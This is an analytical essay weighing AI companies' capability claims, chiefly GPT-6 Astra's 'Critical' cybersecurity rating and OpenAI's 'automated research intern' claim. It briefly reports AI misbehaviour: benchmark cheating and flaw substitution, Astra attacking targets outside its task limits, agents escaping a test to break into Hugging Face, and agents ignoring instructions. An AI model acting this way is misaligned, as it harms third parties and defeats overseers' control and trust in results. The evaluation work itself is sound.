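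In April, the public could not repeat the experiments, but about 50 organisations and a government institute could test the model, and maintainers could check the flaws reported to them. A patch makes a flaw public without revealing how Anthropic found it. Outsiders still have to trust the company's statement that the model found nearly all of the flaws with no human help after the first prompt.

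Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that the announcement is weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a model this strong. The company would announce one 90% of the time if it had it, and 60% of the time if it didn't. After the announcement, the probability that the company has the model is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If the company would make the announcement whether or not it had the model, the probability would stay at 50%. A motive to exaggerate makes an announcement less informative, but it doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before. If an independent test then gives a result that is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability rises from 60% to about 94%, whatever the company's motives were.

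It was therefore reasonable to give the announcement little weight on 7 April, but after the outside tests it would be a mistake to discount the claim itself, at least about exploits.

Critics have interests too. Aisle competes for the same customers and benefits if they believe the system matters more than the model. LeCun founded a company pursuing a different approach to AI. Sacks has invested in SpaceX, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and SpaceX now owns Anthropic's rival xAI. Some of the model's admirers also stand to gain. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against attacks, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the model through their cloud services. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted release at the time, so OpenAI had reason to encourage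 the idea that such models are dangerous.

Aisle has a commercial motive too, so readers who dismiss Anthropic's claim on that ground would have to dismiss Aisle's as well. Aisle's claim is still useful because the company published its transcripts and its scanner. Within two days, a reader found the false-alarm problem by running one of the small models himself, without having to settle what Fort's motives were.

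### What advertising law requires

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims about their products before making them. Vague praise such as "revolutionary" counts as puffery and is exempt.

The FTC applied this rule to a claim about AI in its 2025 order against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the model's developers had trained it to classify only academic writing, and that an independent test found it 53% accurate on general text, little better than a coin toss. The order bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. Workado's claim lacked construct validity because accuracy on academic papers did not support a claim about writing in general.

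The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, asks similar questions. In 2025 it reviewed Microsoft's claim that most users of its Copilot assistant said they were more productive. The division found that the underlying study measured how productive people felt, not how productive they were, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or state its basis. That year it also objected to Apple describing a set of AI features as "available now" when some were not yet available. Companies can ignore the division's recommendations, but it may then refer them to the FTC.

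By these standards, Anthropic's figure of 181 Firefox exploits is an objective claim backed by a test. Its phrase "all but the most skilled humans" is probably also specific enough to need support, and the obvious objection would be that there is no human baseline. Anthropic's phrase "a watershed moment for security" is puffery.

It is less clear whether the rule applies to safety announcements. It covers deceptive statements that are likely to affect a customer's decisions. The *Project Glasswing* page lists prices and tells customers where they can use the model, so it looks at least partly like an advertisement. A technical post or safety report is closer to research, which has stronger protection as free speech. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on a claim that a model is too dangerous to release. Consumer protection cases usually concern products that are worse or less safe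 than the seller said, whereas an exaggerated warning makes a product sound less safe than it is, even if buyers take it as a recommendation.

An FTC investigation could bring some clarity. In September 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, and ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that it covers "unfair or deceptive acts". In October the agency subpoenaed records of security incidents and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for incident records suggests that the agency is more interested in whether the companies understated their models' risks than in whether they exaggerated the models' abilities.

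The rule would be only a partial remedy in any case, because it requires a company to have evidence when it makes a claim but not to publish that evidence. Anthropic could comply by keeping unpublished vulnerability reports on file, and customers would be no better able to check the claim than they were in April.

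## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company released it two days later. Anthropic had compared Claude Mythos Preview with skilled humans, but OpenAI applied a written definition, so outsiders can check the evidence against each phrase of that definition.

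### Two ways to reach the threshold

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The exploit condition is that the model can, "without human intervention", find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero-days are flaws that the software's maintainers do not know about and so have not patched, and hardened systems are programs or networks with strong defences. The attack condition is that the model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

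A model could find new flaws without being able to carry out a whole attack. It could also break into a company's network using only known flaws.

Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* dates the High and Critical levels to a 2025 update of the framework, so OpenAI probably did not write them to fit Astra. But OpenAI has not tied the levels to specific scores on its cybersecurity tests. Its system card for Astra gives numerical thresholds only for the biology tests.

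OpenAI also did not say which of the two conditions it thought Astra met. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the rating more plainly. It says that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This resembles the exploit condition but is weaker, because it doesn't mention severity or critical systems and could still be true if a person intervened several times.

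### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the night before, it had concluded it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It based this on expert assessments and on internal tests from the previous few days, but gave no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. As with the biological thresholds, OpenAI committed to precautions without determining that the model had crossed the threshold.

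OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the finding 25 days later. The company had run more tests in the meantime, and it published three kinds of evidence: a perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench, a lower score on a newer set of flaws, and successful attacks on a real browser and operating system under expert supervision. OpenAI did not date the individual tests, so outsiders cannot tell which result changed its verdict. The newer set includes flaws that became public as late as August, so OpenAI probably finished it after the first statement.

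### Known flaws and new ones

The system card and the launch announcement together give these results for Astra and its predecessor:

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known browser flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| Internal set | Exploit 20 browser flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% or 31.5% | 5.5% or 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in varied software | 42.4% | 30.3% |
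| SEC-bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in browser components | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 targets, nearly all through unknown flaws | 45.5% | 4.5% |

Ordinary customers cannot get this performance. OpenAI turned off the product's safeguards for ExploitBench, ExploitGym and its experts' attacks on real software. A note in the September finding describes the benchmark results as those available through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for approved security workers. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration exploit with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Testing without safeguards is the right choice for a capability threshold, but the resulting rating describes the underlying model, not the version on general sale.

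ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Its 41 flaws all come from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It gets five attempts, with partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit if any attempt takes control of the program. Because one success in five attempts is enough, a model can get a perfect score without succeeding reliably. If attempts were independent, a model with a 56% chance of success on each attempt would have an even chance of scoring 100%.

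OpenAI believes contamination may have inflated Astra's score, because the flaws are old and public. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control. The scoring rule does not appear to penalise this, although ExploitBench is supposed to measure whether a model can exploit the given flaw. The episode does show a useful skill, since real attackers also reuse old flaws.

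To reduce the problem, OpenAI collected 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this set according to the launch announcement, but 31.5% according to an appendix that OpenAI added to the system card on 22 September. OpenAI does not appear to have explained the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under the test's limit of 300 turns, which cut some of its attempts short, and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

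Contamination could explain most of the drop from 100% to 39% or very little of it, because the newer test is also harder and seems to be scored differently. It requires full control, including in official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow this at all. The score is apparently an average over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 is 7.8, which isn't a whole number, whereas ExploitBench counts the best of five. If Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt at every flaw, its best-of-five score would be about 92%, but if it always exploited the same flaws, that score would still be 39%. With only 20 flaws, the 95% interval around the 39% could also be as wide as 21% to 60%.

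ExploitGym is much larger, and stricter about shortcuts. Its flaws come from ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and gets no credit unless it takes control. A separate AI judge then checks that it used the intended flaw, which would have disqualified Astra's substitution on ExploitBench. Such checks are necessary, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. With 869 flaws, chance accounts for only about three percentage points either way, so Astra's lead of 12 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is real. (OpenAI removed the benchmark's six-hour time limit for both models.)

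None of this shows where High ends and Critical begins. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model it released later in September, at High. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench, 22.1% on ExploitGym and 5.5% on the internal set, and broke into one of the 22 Sandbox Bench targets. The company's Safety Advisory Group relied on "the totality of the evidence", and the two models' results differed enough to make the decision fairly easy. A future model that scored 18% on the internal set and broke into five of the Sandbox Bench targets would be much harder to classify, and OpenAI has published no rule for classifying it.

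### Attacks on real software

ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the internal set give the model the flaw's location, so they are weak tests of whether it can find one itself. Astra did discover and use two unknown flaws while working on the internal set, and Sandbox Bench consists almost entirely of unknown flaws. But OpenAI's best evidence for the exploit condition comes from its expert-led assessments.

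OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. The model had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 parallel copies of itself. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI barred them from offering ideas or steering the research. This rule is unusually strict, because people who use AI for such work normally suggest where to look and stop the model from following dead ends.

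Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and is withholding the products' names while some systems may still be unpatched. That is sensible, but outsiders cannot judge how well protected the targets were until OpenAI names the products. OpenAI also reports one success per target without stating how many attempts it made, so the assessments show that Astra can succeed but not how reliably.

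Irregular, an AI security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, supplied the main outside evidence at launch. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular sorts the challenges by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. The higher score on Hard than on Medium suggests that these categories are only a rough guide to how a model will perform. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges.

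### The exploit condition, phrase by phrase

"All severity levels" probably means the model must be able to exploit even the most serious flaws, since a model that could exploit only serious ones would be hardly less dangerous. The browser attack is good evidence that Astra can do this. So is a flaw it found during Irregular's tests, which would let someone without an account read and change data in a widely used cloud database. If the phrase means every level, including minor flaws, the reported tests don't show whether Astra meets the criterion, because none sorts its exploits by severity.

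The reported tests also can't establish whether Astra meets the "many" part of the threshold, because OpenAI has never given a number. The expert-led assessments describe two targets. Sandbox Bench adds ten more, but these are components such as file readers, which OpenAI surrounds with more layers of protection in its own systems. Astra's 86 successes in Irregular's tests would be many by any ordinary standard if the targets had been hardened.

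The two testers disagree about hardened targets. OpenAI reports successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In Irregular's browser case, for example, the test setup had switched off the sandbox that normally contains an attack. Both reports could be accurate, because OpenAI gave Astra a great deal of time and many parallel copies, and Irregular may have allowed it less. Irregular's result on the Elite challenges is also weak evidence of inability, since zero successes out of seven is compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%. OpenAI's positive result should therefore carry more weight, provided its description of the targets is correct. "Hardened" is also loosely defined. The High level covers attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so the difference between the two levels depends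 partly on how much protection is reasonable.

The "critical systems" part of the condition has the least support. When OpenAI lists the catastrophes it wants to prevent, it mentions industrial control systems and international finance, but none of the tests it reports attacked a system of that kind, even in simulation. Browsers and operating systems are critical in the sense that hospitals, banks and power companies run them, but if "critical systems" means power grids, this part of the condition is untested.

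Astra comes close to meeting the "without human intervention" condition. The experts did not help it find or exploit anything, but they noticed that the browser build was the wrong one and set a new target. This was a small intervention that a real attacker working alone with the model could also make. A strict reader could still object that the successful attack on the official browser began with a human correction.

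### What the UK institute could and did test

In August OpenAI promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra's cyber capabilities. The tests AISI had contributed to the system card by launch instead concerned how people can oversee the model and whether it stays within the limits of its task. In simulated security exercises, Astra attacked targets outside those limits in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. These results are worrying for other reasons, but they have little bearing on the threshold because they measure Astra's behaviour rather than its capabilities.

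AISI had a practical reason not to test attack capability at the time. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI was ready to resume most testing only at the end of September, almost four weeks after Astra's release.

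Its results came out in December and mostly concern the attack condition. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview took over in April and no deliberately planted way in. The models were given only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is still uncertain after 11 runs, but its 95% interval starts at about 74%.

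According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), the researchers said the findings supported placing both models at Critical. The five hours in that headline is probably the time of the fastest run, because Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

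The test matches much of the attack condition. The models had only a general goal, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which is good evidence of novel strategies. It is more doubtful that the attacks were "end-to-end", because a mistake in the network's setup gave the models access to internal systems from the start. They still had no login credentials, but they skipped much of the work of getting in. AISI plans to test starting points inside and outside the network in the next version.

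The network was hardened, but AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and nobody was watching for intruders. AISI had also disabled the models' product safeguards, as OpenAI had in its own tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the network's design, warned that the results did not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". The centre also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

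AISI's result therefore supports the Critical rating more strongly than anything OpenAI published in September about whole attacks, and OpenAI did not design the test. The result does not confirm OpenAI's claims about unknown flaws in many critical systems, but a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions to be rated Critical.

### What the label cost OpenAI

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model with Astra's cyber capabilities even when only the company's own staff use it. From August, OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened its file encryption and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new rules. It delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks. At launch, it limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. It warned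 customers that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

These costs are some evidence that OpenAI meant what it said. As with Mythos Preview, a company loses sales when it holds back a product, which partly answers the charge that such announcements are marketing.

However, it is hard to know how much of the burden came from the label. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from an internal cyber test and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. OpenAI would have needed much of this security work whatever rating it gave Astra.

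OpenAI also introduced many of the measures in August, when it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Saying on 1 September that Astra met that level probably cost OpenAI little more, and it brought a second round of publicity two days before the launch. The delays and restrictions are therefore reasonable evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but poor evidence that it was confident Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI left GPT-6 Sol at High, which shows that it does not label every new model Critical. But this was also convenient, because OpenAI could sell a cheaper model with the lighter safeguards it had already built for GPT-5.6.

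## OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern"

On 6 September 2026, three days after it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. The Critical rating for cybersecurity had required OpenAI to add safeguards, but meeting this goal only earned it credit. OpenAI had set a deadline for the goal but no pass mark, and it defined "research intern" in the same post that declared the goal met.

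### How the wording changed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 in a livestream in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him calling that date "plausible". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, presented the roadmap. According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, the intern would use massive amounts of computation to significantly speed up researchers' work. A fully automated researcher, able to complete large projects independently, would follow by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Pachocki's warning that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI".

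In September 2026 OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

If the summary of the roadmap is accurate, OpenAI's goal changed from speeding up researchers to building a system that can finish three-day tasks. A system could meet either goal without meeting the other. It could speed researchers up by instantly answering their technical questions, even if it never finished a three-day task. A system that did finish such tasks would save researchers no time if checking the results also took three days. Some of OpenAI's evidence is about researchers' speed, and some is about what the system can do.

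### What OpenAI measured in September

Most of the September figures measure inputs. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. The research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" (eight hours of an agent's running time each) for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people had worked.

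These figures show that researchers find agents worth using, but not how much the agents get done. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a workday to the total, and someone who runs four agents at once for that long adds four workdays. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Other figures measure activity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that each active contributor was producing several times as much code as before 2025. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. OpenAI warns that such figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

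Changes in how researchers get technical help may be more telling. They posted fewer requests for it in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding troubleshooting sessions because attendance had fallen. Agents seem to have taken over work that colleagues used to do, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced.

Only the success rates are directly relevant to the September definition. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, and found that success rates generally rose from January to July. However, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

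OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change a success rate substantially. If 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are unclear, the reported rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The unclear cases are unlikely to be a random sample, because it is easy to see whether a program runs but may take weeks to find out whether an analysis was any good. OpenAI also dropped data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which would tend to remove very long tasks if researchers rarely delegate them.

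The classifier may also have missed mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. METR (2025) found a similar problem with automatic tests of code, which overestimated what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do because they did not check for faults such as missing documentation. In its account of its methods, OpenAI does not state how often the classifier agrees with human judges.

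### The November figures

OpenAI's follow-up report, published on 18 November, counts tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October, OpenAI estimates, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates differ widely by type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) supplies the second and fourth figures here:

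| Type of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Few individual jobs therefore have a success rate close to the overall 46%. A researcher could leave an agent to watch a training run, but would have to expect it to fail three times in four at writing serving code.

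Spending grew much faster than success. The median researcher's daily use rose from about $600 in mid-August to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. If OpenAI had judged its intern by spending, the intern would have seemed four times as good after about two months.

### How delegation can change a success rate

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such a selection effect can be large.

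A success rate can double, like OpenAI's, even if the agents haven't improved, because researchers may learn which jobs agents are good at and give them more of those. For example, suppose agents always succeed at 80% of monitoring jobs and 20% of coding jobs. If researchers gave them 5 monitoring jobs and 95 coding jobs in March, they would complete 4 and 19 on average, a success rate of 23%. If researchers gave them 43 monitoring jobs and 57 coding jobs in October, they would complete 34.4 and 11.4 on average, or about 46%.

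Selection can also hide progress. If the agents improved to a 90% success rate on monitoring and 40% on coding, but ambitious researchers switched from assigning an even split of jobs to assigning 10 monitoring jobs and 90 coding jobs, the overall success rate would fall from 50% to 45%.

OpenAI's findings provide some evidence for both effects. In September it reported notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November. It also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. Comparing tasks of the same length removes part of the second effect, though two four-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

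Selection probably doesn't account for the whole rise, since the imaginary researchers had to increase monitoring from 5% to 43% of their requests to produce it. OpenAI could show how much selection does account for by publishing the success rate for each type of work in both months. Readers could then apply March's mix of tasks to October's success rates. In the imaginary case, that calculation gives 23% for both months.

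Neither report shows how well agents would do on the tasks researchers keep for themselves. Researchers presumably keep many of those tasks because they expect an agent to fail.

### Does the evidence meet the definition?

"Under human direction" allows a good deal of help. Human interns also ask questions and get corrected, so it would be unfair to count only unaided success. But if agents finish 35% of half-day tasks alone and another 35% after someone steps in, their success rate is either 35% or 70%, depending on whether help counts. The amount of help also matters, because it could be anything from a one-line clarification to the idea that solves the problem, in which case the researcher has done the intern's work.

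There is much less evidence for the phrase "a few days". The longest tasks in either report's headline success figures take a person four to eight hours, a working day at most. In October, the odds of success were 46 to 54 on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35 to 65 on four-to-eight-hour tasks, so doubling the length reduced the odds by about 37%. As a rough extrapolation, if the odds kept falling at that rate, agents working without help would complete about 17% of tasks that take a person three eight-hour days. That estimate is for October, and the rate was presumably lower a month earlier, when OpenAI declared the goal met.

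OpenAI published better evidence elsewhere, in the GPT-6 Astra system card. It includes a test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. These are well-defined research tasks, and some are as long as the claim requires. However, the score doesn't separate bugs that took hours from bugs that took days. If nine or fewer took days, Astra could have failed all of them and still scored 78%. Debugging also often means searching through large amounts of information, which computers do quickly, so success at it may not carry over to other work that takes people days.

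AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an outside test that gave agents more time and a harder kind of task. A team based at Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave those questions to leading AI agents, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original researchers rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but they dropped them early based on poor data and never fundamentally changed course after the first day.

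This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because the questions were open-ended and OpenAI's definition covers only well-defined tasks. The sample was also only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But the agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. This is relevant to OpenAI's definition because a system that works under human direction needs to follow such instructions.

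None of this compares agents with human interns. The nearest thing is the opinion of Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, who said in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors*. Nobody has published how often human interns complete tasks that take a skilled researcher most of a day. They might well complete fewer than 35% of them. If so, "intern" is a modest label and OpenAI may deserve it.

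Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) correctly objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade, which is a reason to read the definition closely. But Fortune (2026) called the September post an unusually detailed picture of automation inside a leading company, and OpenAI published figures that weaken its own claim, including the intervention rate. The claim is defensible if "can" means that the system sometimes completes a well-defined task of several days with help. The published evidence does not support the stronger reading, that a researcher could hand over such a task and expect a sound result.

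### A mid-career engineer for every researcher

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has its own thresholds for this kind of ability, which it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. The signs would be either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

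High is an uplift threshold, because it concerns what researchers achieve with the model. But the tests in the system cards measure how well the model works alone on tasks such as fixing bugs or speeding up the training of a small language model. A model could do well on these tests and still slow a team down by producing work that takes a long time to check.

The ratings have changed quickly. OpenAI placed its programming model GPT-5.2-Codex below High in December 2025. On 3 September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra below High too, partly because the debugging score fell short of its indicative threshold. That rating was consistent with announcing a research intern three days later, since an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the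 public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms that the companion model GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below High.

The November report on research includes a survey that follows the definition of High almost word for word. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The 95% interval for that proportion runs from about 82% to 99%, so chance is not the main worry. But the respondents work for the company that makes the model, and they reported a preference, not an effect on their research. People can feel more productive than they are, as in the advertising case about Microsoft's Copilot. The newest internal model may also have been stronger than the one on sale.

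In a second survey, OpenAI asked 101 research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. That implies that 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without them, so the agents add the equivalent of two-thirds of a colleague for each person who remains. That is near the High threshold, though slightly short of a whole engineer each. In a separate question about computing power, the median answer was 30% of the team's supply. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, and some staff may have been reluctant to give up their colleagues.

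Interviews with researchers suggest that the models were still assistants. The researchers said people came up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some researchers who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change.

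thezvi praises OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High instead of dodging the question. The admission was fairly cheap, however. The framework's only listed requirement at High for self-improvement is a set of security controls, and GPT-6.2 Astra already needed controls at least that strict because of its biology and cybersecurity ratings. The next level would cost far more. A Critical rating would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, so its incentive to interpret the evidence cautiously will be weaker just when the decision matters most.

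### Naam's comparison with METR's time horizons

The in-house figures also provide a check on METR's time horizons. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the horizons with work at OpenAI and Google. He calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after adjusting the length upward to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long.

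A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it would soon close if in-house performance kept up with the trend. Naam's more serious argument is that it isn't keeping up. He finds that from June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

Nobody appears to have answered Naam directly, but the objections to his Google figure apply here too. Replacing his extrapolated 80% horizon with the one measured for Claude Mythos Preview shrinks the gap at OpenAI to a factor of 15. METR's staff have an advantage over its contractors on familiar code, which could explain a gap of that size. Naam accepts that METR expected a gap of up to tenfold for this reason.

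His argument about growth depends on the success rate he chose. A curve with the same shape as METR's, drawn through OpenAI's two published figures for each month, gives these rough estimates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Reported success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Estimated task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

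The task length at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than the doubling time of just over four months that METR reported in January, but the length at 80% success hardly grew. The 80% estimates are less reliable because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to 15 minutes, and a change in what researchers delegate could distort all four estimates. Still, the estimates agree with Naam's finding and suggest that agents improved mainly by sometimes completing long tasks, without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

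METR's figures also depend on how cheating is scored. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours if attempts in which it cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. A researcher who wanted the work done would count those attempts as failures. The lower figure is about five times the October estimate of 2 hours and 13 minutes, although OpenAI's researchers had newer models than Sol by then.

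thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Naam's, based on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. The two are not strictly incompatible, since agents that fail often can still speed up research if someone can cheaply discard the failures. Naam's figures are the better guide to work that has to be right the first time.

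## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold in its safety framework for AI that speeds up AI research. In a system card dated one day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where the company expects its research to go and the system card is about one model. Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast AI capabilities are improving, whereas OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement concerns how much a model helps each researcher.

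### The current wording

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a threshold for AI that can automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic assesses this ability only in AI research, partly because it is easier to measure there.

A company's models can meet the threshold by being good enough to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic wrote in November that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this. The alternative is "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

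- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in the overall capabilities of AI.
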